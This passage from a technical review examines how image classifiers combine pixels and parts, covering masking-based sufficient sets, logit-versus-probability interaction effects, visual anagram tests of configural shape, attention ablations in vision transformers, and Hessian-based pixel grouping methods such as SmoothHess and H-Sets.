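These terms don't correspond to strong and weak interactions. Suppose a classifier's confidence depends on four patches and reaches 1 when all four are visible:

| Rule | Sufficient sets | Sub-explanations with at least half the confidence | Interaction of patches 1 and 2, others visible | Interaction of patches 1 and 3, others visible |
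|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each patch adds 0.25 | One set of four | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All four patches are needed | One set of four | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patches 1 and 2, or patches 3 and 4 | Two sets of two | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The additive rule is the most compositional, and its patches don't interact at all. Jiang and colleagues similarly compare compositional behaviour to a linear sum. They also say that compositional networks use several patches jointly. This is true in that no single patch is enough, but patches can be used jointly in this way without interacting.

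Their results for a selection of networks were as follows:

| Network | Type | Sufficient sets per picture | Patches per set | Sub-explanations with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
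| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| Nest-T | Transformer | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6,006 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt had thousands of sub-explanations, while the other convolutional networks had hundreds. Distilled transformers, which learn partly by imitating a convolutional network's outputs, also had hundreds. Distillation reduced the count for DeiT-S by about 80%, so attention and convolution alone don't fully explain these differences.

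The older convolutional networks don't fit the label "disjunctive" well. They had few sub-explanations, but they also had the fewest alternative sets, and those sets were about as large as DeiT-S's. Newer convolutional networks and distilled transformers fit it better because they had more sets, and those sets were smaller.

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues changed ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T step by step. They first reduced the area that each layer combines, then replaced the networks' layer normalisation, a step that rescales the features at each position. Group normalisation similarly rescales groups of features together, while batch normalisation treats each feature separately. The numbers of sub-explanations with at least half the confidence were:

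| Version | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller areas | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller areas and group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller areas and batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

Smaller areas reduced the count by about 40%, and switching from layer to batch normalisation reduced it by almost a further 80%. Accuracy barely changed. With smaller areas, ConvNeXt-T classified 81.3% of pictures correctly using layer normalisation and 80.8% using batch normalisation.

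The researchers found that the largest features were more dominant in networks that use batch normalisation, and they suggest this is why losing those features lowers confidence more. The difference could also come from how the features are rescaled. After training, batch normalisation rescales each feature by a fixed amount, while layer normalisation calculates the scale from each image. If masking weakens every feature equally, layer normalisation can restore their strength and keep confidence high. This can't fully explain the difference, because distilled DeiT-S also uses layer normalisation but has few sub-explanations.

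The counts are hard to interpret because a network can get a high count from a few very large sets, even if its confidence doesn't fall especially gradually. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of 12 has 4,094. Nine sets of eight patches therefore have at most 2,286, so Swin-T's average of 7,268 must come either from a minority of pictures with much larger sets or from counting the same subset more than once.

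This problem affects the normalisation results less. With either layer or batch normalisation, the ConvNeXt with smaller areas averaged 9.3 sufficient sets of about 6.5 patches each, but the number of sub-explanations still differed between the two by a factor of almost five.

The results also depend heavily on the baseline. When Jiang and colleagues used grey instead of blur, the number of sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet50. The networks stayed in the same order, though the gaps between them shrank. The finding that transformers need larger sets no longer held, because Swin-T needed an average of 7.0 patches and ResNet50 needed 7.7. A blurred patch still shows rough colours and shapes, and some networks may use these better than others.

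### When the output scale creates the interaction

Jiang and colleagues measured confidence as a probability, while Brendel and Bethge used logits. Patches whose effects add up in logits can appear to interact in probabilities, as the eyes did in toy classifier A.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes. The logit of one class stays at 0, and two patches each add 2 to the logit of the other:

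| Visible patches | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| Patch 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Patch 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | 4 | 0.98 |

In logits, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. In probabilities, it is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28.

The sign of the interaction depends on the starting logit. If the logit is −4 with both patches masked and each patch still adds 2, the probability is 0.02 with neither patch visible, 0.12 with either one, and 0.50 with both. The interaction is +0.28, so the patches show synergy in the probability even though their effects on the logit are additive.

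The choice of scale can also decide whether a network counts as compositional or disjunctive. When each patch adds 2, one patch gives just under 90% of the full confidence, so both are needed to form a sufficient set. If each patch adds 2.1 instead, one patch gives just over 90%, so either patch is a sufficient set by itself, even though the classifier adds up its evidence in the same way.

A perfectly additive network such as a BagNet can lose its confidence suddenly when patches are removed, as if it needed all the patches together. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a class usually has a low probability before any patch adds evidence. Suppose each of ten patches adds 1 to the logit of the correct class, and the logits of the other 999 classes stay at 0. The probability of the correct class is 0.96 with all ten patches visible, 0.75 with eight and 0.29 with six. Removing four patches reduces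 the logit by 40% but the probability by 70%.

Other researchers have warned about this outside image classification. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) notes that equal changes in log odds don't produce equal changes in probability. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining logits because probabilities are generally not additive. Yet *SVARM-IQ* (2024), which estimates Shapley interactions, uses the probability of the predicted class for its vision transformer. Some of the redundancy it measures could arise because probabilities can't exceed 1.

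Probabilities are the right measure of how confident a classifier remains when part of an image is hidden, but logits are better for testing whether the network combines patches before it reaches a decision. The logit for a single class can miss some of a patch's effect, because the patch may mainly lower the score of a rival class. The difference between the two classes' logits would include that effect without adding the softmax's nonlinearity.

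### From joint use to wholes and parts

Some uses of global structure require interactions. If a classifier recognises a bicycle by the relative positions of its wheels, wherever the bicycle is in the picture, then the effect of one wheel on the output has to depend on where the other is. A BagNet can't do this if the wheels are farther apart than its patches are wide. The stronger interactions in deeper networks make this kind of recognition possible, but masking alone can't show whether the networks use relative positions.

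A classifier doesn't always need interactions to be sensitive to arrangement either. An additive classifier could give 2 points for an eye in the upper half of a picture and none for an eye in the lower half. Moving the eyes to the lower half would then reduce the score, even though no patches interact. BagNets can't do this because they apply the same rule at every position, but a network that keeps track of each patch's position could.

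Jiang and colleagues found that Swin-T needed an average of eight patches, about 16% of the picture. These could be eight pieces of a dog's head, several separate parts, or a stretch of fur with some grass behind it. They chose the grid before running the networks and didn't compare the sufficient sets with part labels, so a compositional result can't show whether a network treats a head as a unit.

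Their comparison of networks gives a small reason to doubt that the important regions are just the object's parts. They revealed the pixels one network ranked most important first, and measured how quickly another network became confident. On a scale where 1 means full confidence throughout, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with the pixels chosen for VGG19, but VGG19 scored only 0.65 with those chosen for ConvNeXt-T. An object's parts are the same for both networks, so the difference must come from what each network uses or how it responds to partly hidden images.

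## Whether classifiers notice when the parts are rearranged

Masking can show that a classifier relies on two eyes and a mouth, but not whether their positions matter. To test this, experimenters move the parts while leaving each one intact. If the classifier uses their arrangement, its score should fall.

A classifier's score on rearranged images can mislead whether it falls or stays the same. Cutting up a picture creates new edges and destroys small features that cross the cuts, so the score may fall even if the classifier ignores the overall arrangement. The score may also stay the same because one piece is enough to identify the object. A classifier that recognises an elephant by its trunk can give the same answer when the legs move, even if it could use the shape of the body when the trunk is hidden.

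### Silhouettes in the wrong order

Early tests mostly used convolutional networks and silhouettes, which have an outline but no texture. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) rearranged the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. Small changes to the contour made the networks fail but gave people no difficulty. The researchers concluded that the networks recognised short edges and how they join, but didn't represent global shape at all.

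Starting with correctly classified silhouettes makes sense, because rearranging the parts can't cause an error on an image the network already got wrong. But *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) cites a finding that networks classify only about 40% of silhouettes correctly, so this selection may have favoured objects that networks can recognise from a distinctive local detail, such as an ear or handle.

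Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature*, compared people and convolutional networks on animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette along its horizontal midline, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. This reduced people's accuracy but not the networks'. These pictures are labeled "Frankenstein" in the raw data, which also include whole and fragmented silhouettes (Baker, 2022, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature*).

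*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* points out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. The flip also leaves the arrangement within each half intact, so a network could recognise a head from the positions of the ears, snout and neck and give the same answer after the flip. The result is therefore evidence against networks using the whole outline, but not against them using the structure within a part.

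Kellman, Baker and Garrigan (2023) expressed the sceptical view in the title of their commentary, *For deep networks, the whole equals the sum of the parts*. Taken literally, the title is a stronger claim than the silhouettes can support. A network can be insensitive to the arrangement of parts without simply adding up its evidence. For example, the output of a version of toy classifier B that only checks for the parts does not depend on their arrangement, yet the eyes still interact.

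Sensitivity to arrangement also depends on the task a network is trained for. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) examined networks trained on faces. The researchers altered either the features of a face, for example by replacing the eyes or mouth, or their placement, and measured how much the network's internal description of the face changed. They note that the placement of features helps to tell faces apart, whereas the positions of windows don't help to decide whether a building is a house. Object classifiers may have ignored arrangement in the older tests because it was of little use in the task they were trained on.

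### Scrambling features inside a network

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, rearranged features without cutting up the picture, which would have created false edges. They trained base networks whose features each depend on a square 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide. They then froze each base network and trained a follow-up network to combine its features across the picture. To change the arrangement, they shuffled the positions of the base network's features before passing them to the follow-up network.

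The researchers used 75,471 sketches in 125 classes, 37,322 colour photographs of animals in 50 classes, and ImageNet. With the features in the right places, the follow-up network raised accuracy a lot for sketches if the base features were small, but only a little for the animals and ImageNet. A follow-up network that couldn't combine different positions helped only slightly on any dataset. When they trained the follow-up network on scrambled features, the gain for sketches shrank and the gains for the other datasets disappeared.

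This scramble was the same for every picture, so it removed no information about the arrangement. It mainly separated neighbours, which the follow-up network's 3-by-3 filters combine. The smaller gain could therefore come from losing local combinations, such as two lines that meet at a corner.

Another of their tests makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They trained the follow-up network normally and scrambled the features only during testing. Swapping features between neighbouring positions reduced performance much less than scrambling them across the whole picture, so the layout beyond immediate neighbours probably matters too.

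For each class, the researchers divided the F1 score after scrambling by the score before. F1 combines the share of a class's pictures that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. With 11-pixel features, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 for ImageNet classes and from 0.61 to 0.96 for the animals. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras were among the classes that lost least, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among those that lost most. The result for rapeseed fits that of Cheng and colleagues, who used a very different measurement and gave rapeseed blossom as an example of a local texture.

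Even for sketches, base features wider than 47 pixels (about 4% of the picture's area) gave little benefit. The researchers also looked for the smallest crop of each picture that a network could still recognise. The network with the widest features could recognise a zebra from its face or stripes alone. For sketches of horses, the smallest crops included groups showing hair, the side of the head, and legs.

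Farahat and colleagues conclude that networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and report no evidence that the networks capture an object's global shape. This fits the part hypothesis fairly well, because a part such as a horse's head is itself an arrangement of smaller features. But these convolutional networks were all trained to name classes, and newer models trained in other ways behave differently.

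### Pictures that form two animals

A visual anagram is a set of image pieces that shows one object in one arrangement and a different object in another. A classifier that ignores the arrangement can't recognise both. Recognising both is therefore more informative than success in the silhouette tests, where the rearranged picture has no correct label of its own.

The Harvard researchers Doshi, Fel, Konkle and Alvarez used such pictures in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Each picture has 16 square pieces in a 4-by-4 grid. The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a text description. At each step, the model calculated one correction to make the picture look more like, for example, a wolf, and another to make the rearranged picture look more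 like an elephant. The researchers put the pieces of the second correction back in their original positions and added the two corrections. Every description specified simple black paint on a grey background, so that texture would provide little information about what the picture showed.

The main test has 72 pairs of pictures, drawn from nine animals. The configural shape score (CSS) is the share of pairs for which a model recognises both pictures:

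$$\mathrm{CSS}=\frac{\text{pairs with both pictures correct}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Random guessing would give a CSS of 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that ignored the order of the pieces would score 0, even if it recognised one picture in every pair, because it would give the same answer for both. A model with an independent 50% chance of recognising each picture would score about 25%. The score therefore depends both on noticing the arrangement and on recognising painted animals. The researchers report that even models with a poor CSS can classify single anagram pictures, so the unusual style probably isn't the main reason they score poorly.

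The two pictures aren't perfectly matched. They are 256 pixels wide, but the models receive only the central 224, so pieces at the border lose a 16-pixel strip, and different pieces are at the border in each arrangement. The paper also mentions rotating the pieces, although its formal definition only moves them. A rotated piece could have quite different features for a classifier. These flaws might add a few correct pairs to a score, but they can't easily explain why models differ so much.

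A more serious concern is that neighbouring pieces can form an identifying feature where they meet. BagNets ignore arrangement beyond small patches, and the best of them recognised only four of the 72 pairs, so features up to 33 pixels wide aren't enough to recognise most pairs. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a feature 100 pixels wide could join an eye to an ear across a seam without covering the whole animal. A high CSS is therefore good evidence that a model uses structure larger than 33 pixels, but weaker evidence that it uses the whole object.

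### Which models recognise both animals

The researchers tested 86 models. The table shows some of their results, with ImageNet accuracy where they report it:

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | CSS | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Class labels | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | – | 16.7% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
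| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with text | – | 77.8% | 56 |

The best models came close to people. The people saw each picture for 0.75 seconds, then half a second of visual noise, before choosing one of the nine animals. When the researchers repeated the models' test with 1,440 pairs, the scores correlated at 0.99 with the original ones, so the small number of pairs in the original test isn't a serious problem.

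These results supersede the older claim that deep networks in general have no access to global shape. Even ResNet-50 got 12 pairs, more than a classifier that can't detect arrangement could get, though it may have used medium-sized features that cross the seams.

SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 have similar ImageNet accuracy but very different scores. Part of the gap could come from how the models answered. The researchers compared SigLIP's description of each picture with text for the nine animals, while the ViT answered through ImageNet's 1,000 classes. DINOv2 also answered through those classes and still recognised 44 pairs, so the answering method can't explain the whole pattern.

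Several training methods that make networks prefer shape to texture also barely changed the CSS. A common test of this preference shows a network a cat's outline filled with elephant skin and records which animal it names. A network can choose the outline more often just because it has become worse at recognising textures.

The researchers attribute the high scores to training that links small regions to the whole picture. In DINOv2's training, one network sees a small crop and learns to match the output of another that sees a larger crop. Text about a picture also tends to describe more than one small region. The explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training data, so it needs a controlled test.

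Attention by itself treats patches as an unordered set, so a transformer needs to be given each patch's position. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned list of numbers for each place in the grid, while rotary position embedding (RoPE) makes attention depend on the patches' positions relative to each other. In their comparison of position encodings, versions of ViT-B/16 with RoPE recognised between 35 and 38 pairs, and the standard model recognised 17. If the models were otherwise trained in the same way, relative positions make it much easier to learn arrangements.

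Transformers also use position on ordinary classification tasks. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the positional features among patches inside vision transformers that use the standard encoding, and accuracy fell by 24 to 31 percentage points. This tests rearrangement without cutting up the image, because the content of each patch stays intact. But shuffling can also assign distant positions to neighbouring patches, so some of the loss could come from disrupted local structure.

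### Limiting attention to near or far patches

To find out how DINOv2-B/14 recognises anagrams, the Harvard researchers restricted its attention in one block at a time. A block is a layer of attention followed by a step that processes each patch separately. Allowing attention only between nearby patches lowered the score most in the middle blocks, while allowing it only between distant patches had little effect.

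The class token, which gathers the information for the final answer, could attend to every patch in both conditions, so the network could still collect evidence from the whole picture when patches could only use their neighbours. The fall in the score suggests that patches need context from each other before the class token collects their information.

The researchers call attention between patches more than two steps apart "necessary and sufficient" for the score. This is too strong, because all the other blocks kept their full attention. The comparison was also unequal. A patch away from the border has 13 of the 256 patches within two steps, including itself, so the "near" condition removes 243 patches and the "far" condition removes only 13. The experimenters could separate the effect of distance from the effect of losing more information by letting each patch attend to 13 randomly chosen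 distant patches and comparing the result with the 13 nearest.

They also blocked long-range attention in all blocks before or after a chosen point, in four sizes of DINOv2 and in ViT-B/16. They measured how similar the final class token was to its original version, and found the largest drops around the middle blocks of the DINOv2 models. They describe this result as a fall in CSS, but a changed class token doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

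*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) was a poster at the annual meeting of the Vision Sciences Society on 19 May 2026. Its abstract reports that high-scoring models enrich the content of patches through long-range interactions, and that removing these interactions in the middle blocks "collapses CSS". It gives no figures for the collapse. No full paper under this title seems to exist, but the experiments on attention match those in the 2025 anagram paper.

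The abstract also describes a method for separating position from content, which closely matches *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), a preprint from January. For that study, researchers ran 5,000 ImageNet pictures through DINOv2-B/14 and a supervised ViT-B/16. They split the features of each patch at each layer into three parts:

$$f^{(p)}(x)=\mu+\mu_{\text{position}}^{(p)}+\mu_{\text{content}}^{(p)}(x).$$

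Here μ is the average over all pictures and positions. The positional part is the average at position p minus μ, and the content part is what remains for picture x.

The positional parts kept the layout of a flat grid through every layer of DINOv2, but in the supervised model they had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. The content parts also changed more between early and late layers in DINOv2. The researchers suggest that the supervised model mostly sharpens its description of an eye, while DINOv2 places the eye in the context of a face. If this is right, DINOv2's description of a part depends on the whole object. But the researchers based this suggestion on overall correlations between layers, and didn't compare how the two models represent eyes.

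Subtracting the average at each position leaves content that averages zero everywhere, so a simple linear test can't recover the position from it, but more complicated traces of position may remain. The link to CSS is only a correlation between two models with different training.

Comparisons between whole pictures support the idea of a change in the middle layers. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar features than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. By the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference, and pictures of the same animal were the most similar. In the last layers of ResNet-50, sharing pieces still mattered most. Saha, Konkle and Alvarez propose a similar account for faces in *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers* (2026).

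### From attention to interactions between pixels

The long-range interactions in these studies are exchanges between positions inside the network, not the interactions between input pixels that masking measures.

Distances inside the network don't correspond directly to distances in the picture. By the middle layers, the features at one position contain information from many others, so even attention between neighbours can carry information from far away. Two distant patches can also interact in the output without attending to each other, because the class token can combine their information. Conversely, attention between distant patches may produce no interaction in the output if later layers only add up the information it carried.

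A model could get a high CSS without any interactions between pieces. It could recognise both animals by adding up evidence that depends on each piece's position, like the additive classifier that scored eyes by their height in the picture. Such a model would make errors if the whole animal were moved sideways without being rearranged. This is unlikely to explain the best scores, but measuring the interactions would rule it out more directly.

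Anagrams are well suited to this because the same two pieces appear in both pictures. An experimenter could use the wolf logit minus the elephant logit as the output, then measure the interaction of every pair of pieces in each arrangement. The next step would be to repeat the measurement with long-range attention blocked in the middle layers:

$$\text{interaction lost}=\Delta_{ij}v_{\text{intact}}(S)-\Delta_{ij}v_{\text{blocked}}(S).$$

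If long-range attention creates the interactions that distinguish the animals, the loss should be larger for distant pieces than for neighbouring ones, and largest in the pictures that the model stops recognising. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The attention results make long-range interactions between input regions likely in high-scoring models, but don't measure those interactions.

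A model could pass this test even if its average pixel interaction falls with distance, as it did for single pixels in digits and small photographs. A picture divided into a 16 by 16 grid of patches has 480 pairs of adjacent patches and 2,250 pairs exactly ten steps apart. Suppose each adjacent pair has an interaction of 0.1 because of shared edges and texture, while 20 of the pairs ten steps apart link important parts of the animal and have an interaction of 1, and the rest have none. The average at ten steps is then about 0.009, less than a tenth of the average for neighbours, although the strongest interactions in the picture are between distant patches.

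Masking single pixels and dividing large patterns among pairs, as earlier sections explained, make distant relations even harder to find.

The two sets of results may not conflict, since they come from different experiments. Singhvi and colleagues may have used supervised transformers like the ViT-B/16 that recognised only 17 pairs. A better comparison would measure interactions at every distance in both ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16, using the same pictures for both and patches as large as an ear or an eye. If SigLIP's advantage comes from combining distant regions, its strongest interactions between distant patches should stand out more than ViT-B/16's, even if the average interaction weakens with distance in both models.

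## Groups of pixels found from second derivatives

In almost every study so far, experimenters first chose regions, such as single pixels, grid cells or hand-outlined noses, and then measured the interactions between them. With second derivatives, they can instead start from one pixel, find the pixels that interact with it, and see what the group looks like. If these groups matched parts such as eyes and beaks without anyone specifying the parts in advance, that would be strong evidence that interactions follow object parts.

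If brightening a pixel in a bird's eye makes the "goldfinch" score more sensitive to a pixel on its beak, the two pixels have a positive entry in the input Hessian. If the sensitivity stays the same, the entry is 0.

### Bending a network made of flat pieces

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere because the gradients change only where a unit switches on or off.

Averaging the Hessian over many noisy copies of the picture doesn't help, because the average of zeros is zero. In SmoothHess, Torop and colleagues instead average the output f over noisy copies and then take the second derivative of that average:

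$$h(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\delta)\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise δ pushes some copies across a fold, so the smoothed function h curves where f only has a crease. To estimate the curvature, the researchers extend Stein's lemma, a result about averages over Gaussian noise, so that it covers ReLU networks:

$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\delta_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x+\delta)\right].$$

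The entry is positive if the gradient at pixel j tends to be higher in the copies where noise has raised pixel i. The calculation uses only ordinary gradients of the original network, so the network doesn't need retraining or modification.

For the earlier example of a single unit, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where masking gave an interaction of 1, the smoothed second derivative with both inputs at 1 depends heavily on the amount of noise:

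| Noise level σ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for the two inputs | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

With little noise, almost no copies reach the fold, while a lot of noise spreads the fold over a wide area. Neither extreme is wrong, but any list of interacting pixels depends on the noise level used.

Torop and colleagues illustrate this averaging with a network trained to output K·x₁·x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the point where the quadrants meet, SmoothHess gives about 2.5, the mean of the four values, at all but the smallest noise levels. Replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus gives 2.5 only over a narrow range of smoothing. The researchers count SmoothHess's result as a success because their method weights all directions equally. But 2.5 isn't the interaction in any of the quadrants, and it has the wrong sign for the quadrant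 where K is −10.

They also tested whether the smoothed Hessian helps predict a network's output for slightly altered pictures. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they used the smoothed gradient, with and without the Hessian, to predict the logit at random points within a distance of 1 from the picture. Adding the Hessian reduced the mean squared error from 0.49 to 0.12. The gradient and Hessian together had the lowest error in all 18 comparisons across MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

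The improvement shows that the networks' outputs curve even close to the original picture, but not all of this curvature comes from interactions. The Hessian's diagonal describes how the gradient at a pixel changes with that pixel alone, and the researchers didn't test the diagonal separately. The changes to the picture are also tiny compared with masking. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a distance of 1 is an average change of about 0.02 in each.

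Torop and colleagues didn't examine whether the interacting pixels in these pictures lay in the same part of an object. Their only result about distance comes from recordings of people breathing out. For one recording, a network with narrow convolutional filters had interactions only between nearby moments, while one with wide filters also had long-range interactions. This supports the suspicion that close pairs interact more partly because of the network's design, but it is one example and doesn't involve images.

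The full matrix is also too large for ordinary photographs. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so its Hessian has about 23 billion entries.

### When the Hessian repeats the saliency map

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, asked how much the Hessian adds to a gradient-based explanation. They used the Hessian of the loss, the negative log probability of the labelled class. Unlike the logits, the loss of a ReLU network has a non-zero Hessian without smoothing, because the softmax is curved.

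Let w_ik be the gradient of class k's logit at pixel i, and p_k the probability of class k. Written out for two pixels, their formula is

$$H^{\text{loss}}_{ij}=\sum_k p_k\,w_{ik}\,w_{jk}-\Big(\sum_k p_k\,w_{ik}\Big)\Big(\sum_k p_k\,w_{jk}\Big).$$

This is a covariance, so the entry for two pixels is large and positive if they tend to favour the same classes. All the interaction comes from converting logits to probabilities, not from the network combining the pixels beforehand.

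Singla and colleagues then prove that when the predicted class has a probability p close to 1 and there are many classes, the matrix is approximately

$$H^{\text{loss}}_{ij}\approx\frac{g_i\,g_j}{1-p},$$

where g is the gradient of the loss. The interaction of two pixels is then just the product of their individual gradients, divided by a constant. Adding it to an explanation rescales the saliency map without changing the pattern.

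The proof applies to ReLU networks. It assumes that the remaining probability is spread equally over the other classes and that the explanation has no penalty favouring a small number of pixels. Under these assumptions, the approximation leaves out a part of the softmax's curvature with a relative size of √(c − 2)/c for c classes, which is 3% for 1,000 classes but 28% for ten. Singla and colleagues leave open what happens with few classes, but with two, their formula gives a matrix proportional to the product of gradients at any level of confidence.

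They checked the result on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50. The explanations with and without the Hessian were similar when the network was confident and could differ considerably when it wasn't. A network with some sigmoid units, which are curved, showed the same trend.

Singla and colleagues' result means that a group of "interacting" pixels found from the loss may only be a group of individually important pixels. It doesn't mean that pixels rarely interact in confident networks. Their formula treats the curvature of a logit as exactly zero, but SmoothHess can measure it.

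### How H-Sets builds and scores a group

*H-Sets*, a CVPR 2026 paper, uses second derivatives of the logit to group pixels. An earlier work in progress, *Hessian Sets*, looked for interacting pairs in Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. *H-Sets* extends that method to larger sets.

The first step replaces the abrupt switch in each ReLU with a gradual one. The researchers found that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions, so they used another approximation. The formula they print approximates the slope of a ReLU, not its output, so their software presumably uses it in place of the slope. Its sharpness depends on a constant τ, which is 0.001 in their illustration. At that value, a unit whose input is 0.1 from the switching point has less than 3% of the curvature it would have at that point. The Hessian therefore mostly reflects units whose inputs are close to the switching point for the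 given picture.

The second step is to choose a starting pixel, or seed. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network, divides the picture into possible regions. The researchers then calculate Integrated Gradients, a saliency map that adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, and take the highest-scoring pixel in a region as the seed.

Next, they calculate only that seed's row of the Hessian, which avoids having to store the whole matrix. Pixels with an entry above 0.5 join the set. If the set isn't full, they repeat the search from the pixels that have just joined. A set can have up to 2,000 pixels for ImageNet and 3,000 for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. They build five sets for each picture, starting from different seeds.

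Only positive entries can pass the threshold, so the method never adds a pixel on the grounds that it is redundant with another. In the smooth version of toy classifier C, where either eye is enough, the entry for the two eyes is −5, so the search would skip it.

Merging also creates sets that don't interact as a whole. The researchers note that if several pixels interact jointly, every smaller group of them interacts too. The reverse isn't true. If the output is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, pixel 1 interacts with pixel 2, and pixel 2 with pixel 3, so merging gives the set {1, 2, 3}. But pixels 1 and 3 don't interact, and the Harsanyi dividend of all three is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

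The last step gives each set a score. For a subset T of its pixels, the method calculates how steeply the logit changes when only the pixels in T move away from black, and averages the absolute slope along the path from a black picture to the real one:

$$\text{score}(T)=\int_0^1\big|\nabla f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))\cdot\hat a_T\big|\,d\alpha.$$

Here x′ is the black picture, and â_T is a vector of length 1 that points from x′ to x for the pixels in T and is 0 elsewhere. The set's score is the sum over randomly chosen subsets, typically 50 to 100.

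The researchers describe this as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but the dividend isolates an interaction by subtracting the effects of smaller sets, and this calculation doesn't subtract them. Toy classifier A only adds up its evidence, so the dividend of its two eyes is 0, but their slope is (2 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.8. A high score therefore means that the logit is sensitive to the pixels, whether or not they interact.

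### Results on ImageNet and birds

The researchers tested the method on four convolutional networks with 1,000 correctly classified pictures. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, fills the gaps using neighbouring pixels and a little noise, and records how far the network's performance falls. Higher values are better. The table compares the sets with MoXI, the patch method from *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, and with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which score pixels individually. The DeepLIFT results come from the supplement to *H-Sets*.

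| Network and dataset | Pixel sets | MoXI | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| VGG16, CUB | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-101, CUB | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
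| DenseNet-121, CUB | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| MobileNetV3, CUB | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The sets did best on CUB and on two of the four ImageNet networks, and DeepLIFT did best on the other two. The researchers also tested Singla and colleagues' explanations with and without the Hessian term. The two versions had the same average faithfulness to two decimal places for every network and dataset, which fits the theorem, at least where the networks were confident.

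For sparsity, the researchers used the Gini index, which is close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the importance. The sets scored between 0.89 and 0.98, compared with 0.57 to 0.81 for Integrated Gradients. But the limit on set size almost guarantees this result. Five sets of 2,000 cover at most 6.6% of the 150,528 colour values in a picture, and everything outside them scores 0, so the Gini index can't be below 0.93. For MobileNetV3 on ImageNet, the measured values are close to what five full, separate sets with uniform scores would give:

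| Maximum members per set | 250 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
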